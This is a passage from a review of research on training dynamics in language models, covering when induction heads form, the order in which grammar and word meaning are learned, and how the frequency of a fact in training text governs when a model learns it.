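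The equation is also less exact than the correlation implies. For Pythia's settings, it predicts induction at about 400 steps, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost none at 1.07 billion. The equation fits the first-generation OLMo even less well. That model used about twice as many tokens per step, which should delay induction by about half if the extra tokens came from a larger batch, but its copying came much later than that, at 8 to 12 billion tokens. Part of the discrepancy may come from definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise and Howe dates the point when copying is good.

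In an artificial task studied by Muşat and colleagues, the time to form an induction head grew with the square of the context length, which seems to contradict the finding about sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. In natural text, a longer context brings more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but in an artificial task it may mainly add wrong positions to attend to.

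### Frequent repetition is not enough

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the rule to be learned the same. They generated text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A (frequency) and the probability that the same B then follows (reliability). They trained 60 small models on different combinations of the two.

Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, even though completed repetitions made up 9% of tokens in both cases. In the fitted model, the final strength of induction was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. How often a pattern occurs therefore can't alone explain whether a model learns to copy. Neither can complexity, since "find the last A and repeat what followed" is equally complex in both texts.

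When Aoyama and colleagues selected natural text with more repeated pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, but it did not start rising significantly earlier or later.

### Simpler solutions can delay copying

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task in which a model must learn everything from context. Each training sequence uses two or three symbols and its own randomly chosen probabilities for which symbol follows which. No fixed bigram table helps, so the model has to count within the sequence. If a symbol i has already had N successors, and j was the successor c times, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

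(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the number of symbols. For the sequence A B B A B B A, a uniform predictor gives B a probability of 1/2. Counting single symbols gives 4/7. Counting what followed A gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 3/4.

Two-layer transformers went through these solutions in that order. Their loss fell quickly to the level of the single-symbol solution, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again as the heads formed the induction pattern. A one-layer model's loss never dropped a second time. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a larger model also went through a trigram stage.

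This resembles the n-gram sequence in ordinary pretraining, but the models did not need the unigram stage to reach the bigram solution, and it probably slowed them down. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which single-symbol counts carry no information, the models learned the bigram solution much faster, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The altered sequences may have helped in other ways too, and Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one.

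Their mathematical analysis complicates the claim that the previous-token head comes first. In a simplified model, the first training step already pushes the later layer towards matching identical symbols, while the earlier layer starts learning to look one place back only at the second step. They saw signs of the same order in real transformers, though less clearly. This is compatible with Howe's measurements, because an induction score stays low until both parts work, so the later layer could be partly ready well before any score rises.

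### Why training stalls and then moves quickly

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by the shape of the loss. For each weight, the gradient is the average, over sequences, of

Σ (model's probability − true probability) × (change in the model's log-probability per unit change in the weight)

with the sum running over possible next tokens. Take a model that has learned the correct bigram probabilities in a task that requires trigrams. Its errors depend on the token two places back. If a small change in any weight affects its predictions only through the most recent token, those errors cancel in the average, and the gradient is zero. Nothing then pushes the model to look further back, even though doing so would lower the loss.

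Varre and colleagues proved that such partial solutions, which they call sub-n-grams, are near-stationary points in a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient reaches zero only in the limit where the sequences become infinitely long and some weights infinitely large. In their experiment with trigrams, both heads in the first layer initially spread their attention evenly. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. One of them then shifted to the token two places back, and the loss fell.

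This explains the pauses better than it explains their order. Under some further assumptions, a solution that uses only the token two places back is also near-stationary, so the theorem does not explain why a model should stop at the ordinary bigram solution instead. It also does not describe how training leaves a plateau.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the abrupt change happens. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence showed two labelled images and then one of them again, with the labels reassigned at random for each sequence. The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and their accuracy later jumped to 99.99%.

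To separate the parts of the circuit, Singh and colleagues fixed some of them at their ideal behaviour from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When the model had to learn only to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly with no jump. When it had to learn only the matching, the fall was also much smoother. They concluded that three gradual processes produce the jump: marking each token with its predecessor, matching, and copying.

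The processes combine more like a product than a sum. Suppose performance is a × b × c, with each factor between 0 and 1. If each factor is 0.1, the product is 0.001; at 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is 0.729. The benefit of improving a is proportional to b × c, so progress is slow while b and c are small and speeds up as they grow. Each part can improve steadily while a test of the whole skill shows almost no progress. The parts also respond to different data. More kinds of image delayed the matching, and more labels delayed the copying.

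The contributions of separate induction heads add together. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest head from a trained model, the remaining heads still reached about 98% accuracy.

### What happens to induction heads later

"In-context learning" also commonly means inferring a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute this ability to function vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task. In the Pythia and GPT-2 models they studied, these heads are distinct from induction heads, but behaving like one type is correlated with behaving like the other. This fits with Olsson and colleagues' finding that some heads in their largest model both copied random sequences and attended to the matching word in a translation. A model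 may therefore start copying at a different point in training from when it becomes able to learn a task from examples, which matters for studies that put examples in their test prompts.

Models can also lose some of their ability to copy. Howe found that Pythia-70M's best induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through training. Limited capacity may explain this drop, and may also explain the small Pythia models' late decline on n-gram text. Howe's result comes from one run, and the PolyPythias repeat runs at this size could show whether the loss is typical.

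## In what order do grammar and word meaning appear?

Language models learn basic inflection and agreement early, mostly within the first few billion tokens, which is also when they start copying from context. They tend to learn structures that link distant words later, and the meanings of some constructions later still. The place of single-word meanings in this order is less clear, because estimates differ by tens of billions of tokens depending on how researchers measure them.

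### Minimal pairs and probes

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Most studies use BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each set testing one point of grammar. The test needs no instructions or examples in the prompt, so it works on very early checkpoints.

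A probe instead tests what information a model's activations contain. Researchers run sentences through a frozen checkpoint, record its activations for each word, and train a small classifier to predict a label from them, such as noun or verb. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the classifier may have learned part of the task itself. In a pilot for *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers with an extra layer scored well even on a model with random weights, so they used linear ones. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) found that classifier accuracy barely changed while the language model improved during training. They suspected that such classifiers memorise the usual label of each word.

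The two kinds of test can give different dates for the same ability. A transformer scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations h by that token's output weights w, so its preference for "are" over "is" is

h · (w_are − w_is)

Suppose h is (1, 2) for plural subjects and (1, −2) for singular subjects, and the difference between the two sets of weights is (0.5, 0). The preference for "are" is then 0.5 in both cases, so the model always chooses "are" and gets half of a balanced test right. A probe that uses the second number in h still makes no mistakes. If training changes the difference to (0.5, 1), the preference becomes 2.5 for plural subjects and −1.5 for singular subjects, and the model is always right.

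*Learning to Read Out* reports a gap of this kind in Pythia-6.9B. At step 512, or 1.1 billion tokens, a linear probe could almost always detect whether the subject of a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Output weights from other intermediate checkpoints did no better, which suggests that the activations also had to change.

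### The first studies of the order

Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM for 50 passes through 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. After each pass, they compared its activations with those of separate networks trained to predict labels. They measured similarity with SVCCA, which finds the combinations of activations in two networks that vary together most closely and computes their correlation. The correlation between two language models with different starting weights was only about 0.64, which was a practical ceiling.

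The LSTM's activations were most similar to those of the network that predicted parts of speech, less similar to those of the semantic-label network, and least similar to those of the topic network, which predicted which of 100 articles a word came from. Similarity to the topic network also took the longest to stabilise. This suggests that the LSTM learns part of speech before topic, but the order may instead reflect how much context each requires, since neighbouring words usually reveal a part of speech and a topic depends on much more of the text.

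Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of knowledge. They trained a copy of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in hidden words as BERT does, and saved about 62 checkpoints. Linear probes for grammatical and similar labels made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training, or about 25 billion tokens. BLiMP scores took 36% of training to reach 97% of their best level, and most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. The general order was the same whether the model trained on Wikipedia, news or stories. However, because the threshold is relative to the model's own best score, a skill that soon stops improving appears to be learned early, even if the model remains poor at it.

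In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues asked whether different models learn grammar in the same order. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on the 67 BLiMP sets and correlated these scores between models. Four small GPT-2 models with different starting weights had very similar patterns of accuracy from step 10,000 onwards. The scores of a small and a larger GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 at the same loss. Training on different text lowered the correlation at first, but the effect shrank as training went on. A model's average score therefore largely predicted which phenomena it had mastered.

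These correlations show that models at a given level of ability do well on the same phenomena, but they don't directly show that each phenomenon starts to improve at the same time. Scores on the sets that test word forms mostly improved together, while scores on the syntax sets followed no typical curve. Neither sentence length nor the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure predicted well which sets a model would do poorly on. This counts against the idea that complexity determines the order, at least if complexity is measured in either of those ways.

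### Why some scores start below chance

Early in pretraining, a model does much worse than guessing on some BLiMP sets. Choshen and colleagues found that a unigram model got every pair right in 7 of the 67 sets and every pair wrong in 8.

When two sentences differ by one word, a unigram model gives a higher probability to the one with the more common word, because the shared words contribute equally to both. If "he" is 100 times as common as "himself", the log probability of the sentence with "he" is higher by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, in every pair. The model therefore scores 100% on a set where "he" is always correct and 0% on one where "himself" is always correct.

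A neural network in its unigram stage has a similar bias. It chooses "himself" only when the context provides more than 6.6 bits of evidence for it, so its accuracy can stay at zero while it is already learning the rule. On three of the eight sets that the unigram model failed completely, Choshen and colleagues' small GPT-2 also started at 0% and later improved. It did well on four of the other five from the start, so even the earliest checkpoints were using some context.

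The same habit can produce a high early score. In one set on reflexive pronouns, a model that always prefers forms like "he" to forms like "himself" gets a perfect score. The small GPT-2 started well on this set and then got worse, as expected if its early success came from word frequency. How early a model passes a BLiMP set therefore depends partly on whether the more common word is the right one.

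Some scores do not recover by the end of training. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracked accuracy on all 67 sets in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy ended well below chance on a set about quantifiers with "there" and on another reflexive set, where it had risen early in training.

### Inflection and the meanings of words

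In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared when models learn morphology, the forms that words take, with when they learn meaning. To test morphology, they gave checkpoints short openings such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." as continuations. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, correct forms were roughly 30 times as probable as incorrect ones.

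To track meaning, they measured how similar the model's representation of a word was to the fully trained model's representation of the same word. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In Olmo 3, correct inflection levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens, while the similarity levelled off at about 2 trillion. They concluded that models acquire morphology before meaning.

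Similarity to the final representation is a weak measure of meaning, though. It is always highest at the last checkpoint. A representation can also carry the right meaning long before it stops changing, just as rotating a map changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns.

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared the distances between words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer) with people's ratings of how similar the words are. They used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In Pythia, the correlation came close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens. The embeddings' agreement with parts of speech and verb classes peaked at about 15% of training, or 45 billion tokens. By these measures, word meaning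 appears no later than syntax. The embeddings kept changing long after these correlations had settled, so change alone does not show that a model is still learning basic meanings.

Broad categories of meaning appear even earlier. *Learning to Read Out* found that by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, a classifier could pick out the members of all 35 categories tested, such as animals, from the output weights of Pythia-160M. Inflection in Pythia is levelling off at about the same time.

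Models also learn the meanings of different words at very different times. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the embeddings of the 100 most common words settled faster than those of the next 100. Each occurrence of a rare word changed its embedding more, but rare words occur so seldom that their embeddings still took longer to settle and kept some trace of their random starting values. The pairs of words that moved closest together after step 20,000 were rare technical nouns and their plurals, which they suggest is because the model was still learning what these nouns meant. They add that their method cannot fully separate the effects of frequency from those of other properties, since the most common words are mostly grammatical ones like "the" and "of".

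The evidence that models learn meaning late is better for whole constructions. In "She can't walk, let alone run", a reader has to work out that running is harder than walking. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested such constructions, called paired-focus constructions, in 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. The model's accuracy on their form peaked much earlier than its accuracy on their meaning. Accuracy on meaning rose above chance only after scores had levelled off on BLiMP and on COMPS, a test of which properties belong to which things. *CxMP* (2026) found a similar delay between grammatical acceptability and constructional meaning in OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

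Scores on COMPS rose early, and a phrase like "let alone" is both rarer than a plural noun and harder to interpret, so these results do not show that meaning is inherently slower to learn than form.

### Do abstract categories or examples come first?

Researchers have long disagreed about how children learn categories such as verbs of giving. On the abstraction-first account, children form general categories early and use them to learn individual words. Its supporters point to errors such as "you can't happy me", in which a child extends a pattern to a word that does not allow it. On the example-first (or exemplar-first) account, children first store phrases they have heard and gradually generalise from them. Its supporters point out that young children often use a verb only with nouns and structures they have already heard with it.

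The accounts predict different behavior across checkpoints. If abstractions come first, a model's predictions should distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" before they distinguish "give" from "sell". If examples come first, the predictions should distinguish individual verbs before they distinguish the classes, and the model should handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones.

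Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested these predictions on 450 checkpoints of a small GPT-2. They collected sentences that stopped just before a noun, such as "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the", where a recipient should follow. With a verb of motion, "to the" should lead to a place instead. For each verb they averaged the model's predictions over many sentences, then compared the verbs by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

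JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the predictions for two verbs, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the model predicts the same words after both verbs.

Verbs of giving separated from verbs of motion about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from one another. For two other classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began together. Individual verbs never diverged first. The distance between classes peaked by step 3,000, but verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

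Jian and Manning also built a simple example-first learner that counted which words occurred near each verb. Its verbs of giving became less similar at first, then more similar as the counts grew, the opposite of GPT-2. So word counts alone do not make verb classes appear first. But the counting model cannot apply what it learns about one verb to another, whereas a network with shared weights can. Such a network is trained more often on a pattern that 35 verbs share than on one specific to a single verb, so frequency could still partly explain why the classes appeared first in GPT-2.

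Three abstractions appeared in the same order in all three training runs. Before step 100, GPT-2 distinguished verbs that need an object from those that do not. It distinguished the verb classes after step 100 and learned relative clauses last. In "The person that they sold the land to", "the person" already fills the place after "to", so no further noun should follow. The model learned this at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", so this abstraction was narrower than a general rule for relative clauses.

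Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns abstractions first. They concede that the order in which it learns the three abstractions could come from how often each construction occurs, and that their results therefore cannot support theories in which complexity sets the order.

Other evidence suggests that models learn specific examples before general rules. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained the grammatical contrast and checked whether it occurred word for word in the training text. On five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on pairs whose phrase occurred in the training text before they did so on the other pairs. The delay was short for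 regular subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular participles such as "broken". Models of the other two sizes generally showed the same pattern.

Muckatira and colleagues checked whether the delay was due to chance in how the pairs were divided by comparing it with the delays from 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes. Six BLiMP sets met their other conditions, and they kept the five that had a significant delay in at least two of three runs. The sixth had no delay. They had already excluded sets that the models learned very quickly, so the result does not cover all of grammar.

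The random divisions also do not control for word frequency. A phrase that occurs in the training text probably contains more common words than one that does not, and a model may do better on it for that reason. A phrase also counted as familiar if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the checkpoint being tested. The delay therefore does not clearly show that models memorise phrases before they generalise.

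The two results can also both be true. A model might begin to treat verbs as members of classes very early but need more training before that knowledge outweighs other influences in unfamiliar phrases.

Adjective order shows how closely a model can combine specific examples with generalisation. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", though the second is not strictly ungrammatical. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) tested this preference on 9,396 sentences. In Pythia-1.4B it formed quickly and was stable after about 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens. Choosing whichever order of the two adjectives was more common in Pythia's training text gave the right answer 86.8% of the time, close to the 91.7% that Pythia-12B achieved with the full sentence.

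Jumelet and colleagues also tracked which adjective pairs had appeared in training before each checkpoint. Accuracy reached about 85% on pairs that had not yet appeared in either order. Memorised pairs can't explain that accuracy, so the model must have learned something about individual adjectives or types of adjective that carried over to new combinations. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later, probably because the pairs that remained unseen were harder.

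### The dates compared

| Phenomenon | Model | Approximate date | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inflection | Pythia | Starts by 100M tokens, levels off at 1B to 10B | Probability of correct and incorrect forms |
| Subject number | Pythia-6.9B | 1.1B tokens, before the outputs show it | Linear probe |
| Broad categories of meaning | Pythia-160M | By 2.1B tokens | Probe of output weights |
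| Adjective order | Pythia-1.4B | Stable at 4.2B tokens | Pairs with natural and swapped order |
| Similarity in meaning | Pythia-12B | Within 21B tokens | Distances between embeddings |
| Stable word representations | Pythia | Starts well after 1B tokens, levels off after 100B | Similarity to the final checkpoint |
| Grammatical and similar labels | RoBERTa | 97% of improvement by about 25B tokens | Linear probes |
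| Verbs with and without objects | GPT-2 small | Before step 100 | Divergence between predictions |
| Verb classes | GPT-2 small | After step 100 | Divergence between predictions |
| Relative clauses | GPT-2 small | Step 950 to 1,900, depending on the verb | Divergence between predictions |
| Meaning of paired-focus constructions | Pythia-12B | After BLiMP scores level off | Accuracy on meaning |

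The rows do not form a single timeline, because some show when a change was first detectable and others show when the score was nearly final. This may explain much of the difference between Pythia's early inflection and RoBERTa's 25 billion tokens. The GPT-2 steps are also not comparable with Pythia's, because the batch sizes differ.

Studies also disagree about whether models learn grammar in separate stages. Jian and Manning found no sign that models had learned relative clauses until long after the verb classes had appeared. They cite a 2023 study by Evanson, Lakretz and King, which found a similar order, but in which the skills improved gradually and in parallel. The difference may come from the tests. Evanson and colleagues used subject–verb agreement to judge whether a model had learned a structure, while Jian and Manning directly measured the model's predictions for the missing noun.

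## How are facts learned, and what decides when?

When a language model learns a fact depends mainly on how often the fact occurs in the training text. Models recall many common facts within the first 200 billion tokens of pretraining, but learn rare ones much later or not at all. A model also first needs a general ability to look facts up, and even equally frequent facts can be learned at different times.

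Training text usually contains much less evidence for a fact than for a grammatical rule. Almost every English sentence with a present-tense verb is evidence for subject–verb agreement, so a model sees millions of examples of the rule within the first billion tokens. It can also apply the rule to a verb it has rarely seen. A person's birthplace can't be worked out from other people's birthplaces, so the model depends on the few passages that mention it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact occur together in OLMo's training text. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average in roughly 2 trillion tokens, or once every 95 billion. Models therefore learn different facts at different points in training, and the average point for a test depends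 on which facts it includes.

### General statistics first, then a plateau, then individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on short biographies of invented people, which let them control how often each person appeared. Each person had a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace and a university. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers trained the model on 20 of these templates and tested it on the other 5, so it could not succeed just by repeating a memorised sentence.

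They compared the model's loss on the attributes with that of an ideal model that has no information about individuals. There were 200 possible universities, for example, so a model that can predict only that a university comes next has a loss of log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, on the answer. A lower loss requires some information about the person.

The loss of a transformer with 44 million parameters quickly reached this no-knowledge level, stayed there for a long time, and then fell as the model learned which attributes belonged to whom. Larger models and a recurrent network, which does not use attention, went through the same three phases. When the models began to recall the people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it.

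Earlier studies of trained models suggest that they recall a fact in three steps:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the name's last token.
2. The MLPs use the full name to retrieve what the model has stored about the person.
3. A late attention layer passes the requested attribute to the position where the model has to predict it.

The third step also matters for learning, because the training signal travels back along the same connections. Before this step works, an error in predicting "Shanghai" mostly changes how the model handles the surrounding words, such as "is a native of", and has little effect on how it handles the name.

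To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved a reference model at several points in training. They trained a new model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of a saved copy. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Each person appeared as often as before, so frequency alone does not explain the wait. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because at those steps the reference model was attending to words that reveal the type of attribute instead of to the name. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, simple solutions delayed copying in a similar way.

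This experiment shows that attention patterns cause the delay, but it doesn't show that the three-step circuit is responsible. The evidence for the circuit is that attention to the name rose during the plateau, which is only a correlation.

### What sets the length of the plateau

The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so each person appears a roughly constant number of times before the plateau ends. This makes sense if a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes go with the name.

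Zucchet and colleagues then made some people more common than others, giving the i-th person a probability proportional to

i^(−α)

With α = 0, everyone is equally common. In a population of 64,000 with α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 700 times as often as in an even population, and the least common about 30% as often. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size, probably because the model builds its recall circuit from the common people and can then use it for everyone else. But the rare people appear less often, so the model takes longer to learn them after the plateau. Uneven populations therefore left the model with more knowledge mainly when training was short or the population was large.

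Natural text already mentions some people and places more often than others. If the same mechanism operates there, the model builds the circuit early, from text about the famous ones, and can then learn rare facts without a separate plateau for each.

Varied wording matters as well as repetition. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained Pythia-160M on one biography of each invented person. The model got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time in those biographies but only 15% of the time in new wording. With five biographies per person, it scored 95% in new wording. Their mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer may explain the improvement. Such a model gives less attention to words that occur with many different answers, so varied biographies push it to rely on the person's name.

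### Small gains, then forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a single encounter with a fact affects a model. They continued training OLMo checkpoints from about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, inserting passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or paraphrased.

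Each encounter with a fact raised the log probability of the right answer over the next few steps, and then the gain faded. The fading slowed with time, so a model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level.

Whether a model learns a fact depends on how far apart its encounters with that fact are. Suppose each encounter doubles the probability of the right answer, a gain of 1 bit, and the model loses 0.6 bits before the next encounter. An answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about 22 encounters to reach 1 in 2. If the model loses the whole bit between encounters, the probability makes no lasting gain.

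Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between encounters with a fact at which a model can still learn it. Such a threshold would explain why models learn popular facts early and never learn some rare ones. But they estimated it by extending fitted lines, and a result on constellations is hard to reconcile with a strict limit. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, although each pair was counted only about once every 95 billion tokens. The result would be easier to reconcile with a limit if the counts missed many mentions.

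The average gain per encounter was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it was no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. Models therefore seem to know more facts late in training because they have been trained on more facts, more often, not because they learn more from each encounter. If natural text produces a plateau like the one in the biographies, it has probably ended by 170 billion tokens.

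### How closely recall follows frequency

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the training documents containing both its subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of correct recall was weak at 41 billion tokens, had reached 0.95 by 125 billion, and was 0.93 at 1.7 trillion (400,000 steps). Accuracy in English was about 80% by 209 billion tokens and hardly rose after that.

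A correlation this high describes groups of facts and is much less informative about any single one. Liu and colleagues also used a frequency cut-off to predict which facts the model knew. The best cut-off gave the correct prediction for 751 of 914 English facts. But the model knew 747 of the 914, so predicting that it knew every fact would have worked almost as well.

Of the 210 facts the model recalled in Arabic, 209 were below the best cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. As evidence, the model's representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. Many of these cases involve relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, so some may be lucky guesses.

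Merullo and colleagues studied how frequency affects the form in which a model stores a relation. For some relations, a single linear formula,

o ≈ Ws + b

turns the model's representation s of any subject, such as Miles Davis, into the representation o of the matching object, "trumpet". They tested each formula by using it to edit the subject's representation so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object. Meeting the two together therefore seems to matter more than meeting either one often.

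In OLMo-7B, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. In OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000. This held no matter when in training a relation reached the threshold, and the most common relations had passed it by the earliest checkpoint tested, at 41 billion tokens. But a model can recall facts without such a formula. For constellations, the edits worked only 44% of the time.

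The link with frequency also holds across architectures. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four designs, including Llama-style transformers and Mamba2, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On a multiple-choice test, the models got 79% to 89% of facts right if these had occurred at least 1,024 times, and 26% to 33% of the rest. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently on the common ones. The researchers fitted the probability of a right answer after x encounters as

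P = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120, depending on the model. For the best model, this gives 12% with no encounters, 34% after 10, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. The curve therefore seems to underestimate recall of the most frequent facts.

Christoph and colleagues repeated the test throughout training, each time counting only the encounters with each fact up to that point. For the less frequent facts, accuracy at a given number of encounters largely settled fairly early in training. Together with the results from OLMo, this suggests that the number of encounters matters more than the stage of training.

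These frequency studies are correlational, but experiments support their findings. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

### Why equally frequent facts can differ

Most frequency counts rely on matching names, which can mislead. A document can mention France and Paris without stating that one is the capital of the other, and it can state a fact about the Buffalo Bills while calling them only "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) reduced the second problem by labelling the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. They trained models on this text and tested one with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps, or about 0.65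 billion tokens.

Between tests, the model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It lost about 5% of the facts that occurred more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that occurred 10 times or fewer. Some of this forgetting is to be expected, because a model can only forget what it has learned, and some may just be unstable answers changing between tests. But *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that continue training on new documents. These models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about frequent entities and hardly learned those about rare ones.

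Timing also mattered in the Wikipedia models. At every frequency level, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The best period also depended on the relation. It was steps 80,000 to 100,000 for countries but 60,000 to 80,000 for religions.

Wording may explain part of the remaining difference in recall. Among facts with more than 1,000 occurrences, the ones the model recalled correctly had more passages that named both entities explicitly, such as "Donald Trump" instead of "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was smaller for less frequent facts and absent for the rarest. Gottesman and colleagues did not test whether changing the wording changed recall, so they cannot conclude that explicit names improve learning.

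How evenly web pages from different years cover a fact may also affect when models learn it. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, measured how much the loss on a question and its answer varied across eight models, each trained on web pages from a different year. Six other models did equally well on variable and stable items early in training, but by the end they scored 7.3 percentage points higher on the variable ones, after correcting for guessing. The gap fell to 1.4 points after fuller controls for difficulty, and variation in loss is only an indirect sign of uneven coverage.

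### Do facts really come after grammar?

On average, models learn facts later than grammar, as *Probing Across Time* found with RoBERTa, but part of the difference in timing may come from the tests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models that had already finished pretraining, and all eight could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. A grammar test in which the model only has to choose between two sentences may therefore give an earlier date than a factual test in which it has to produce a name.

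Frequency explains most of the remaining difference. OLMo had linear representations of its most common relations by 41 billion tokens, which is early compared with the meanings of some rare words and constructions. A test of obscure facts will show later learning than a test of capital cities, although both measure the same kind of knowledge.

Facts do differ from rules in two other ways. A model cannot generalise from one person's birthplace to another's, so evidence does not accumulate across separate facts as it does across examples of a rule. A model also needs a working recall circuit to learn facts, and the attention experiment shows that this requirement can delay learning even when frequency stays the same. However, all facts use the same circuit, so it can explain why the first facts are learned late, but not why one fact is learned after another.

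None of these studies compares a grammatical rule with a fact that occurs equally often, which would be the direct test. Even in the artificial biographies, the general patterns the models learned first were also the most frequent, because every biography contained them while only a few described any one person.

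## Is the order the same in every model, and does that depend on what counts as learned?

Language models from different developers learn many skills in broadly the same order if a skill counts as learned once the model answers a fixed share of test questions correctly. The order is much less consistent across models if the threshold is set relative to each model's own best score. Two skills are more likely to stay in the same order under both definitions if models learn them far apart in training.

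### One set of tasks in many models

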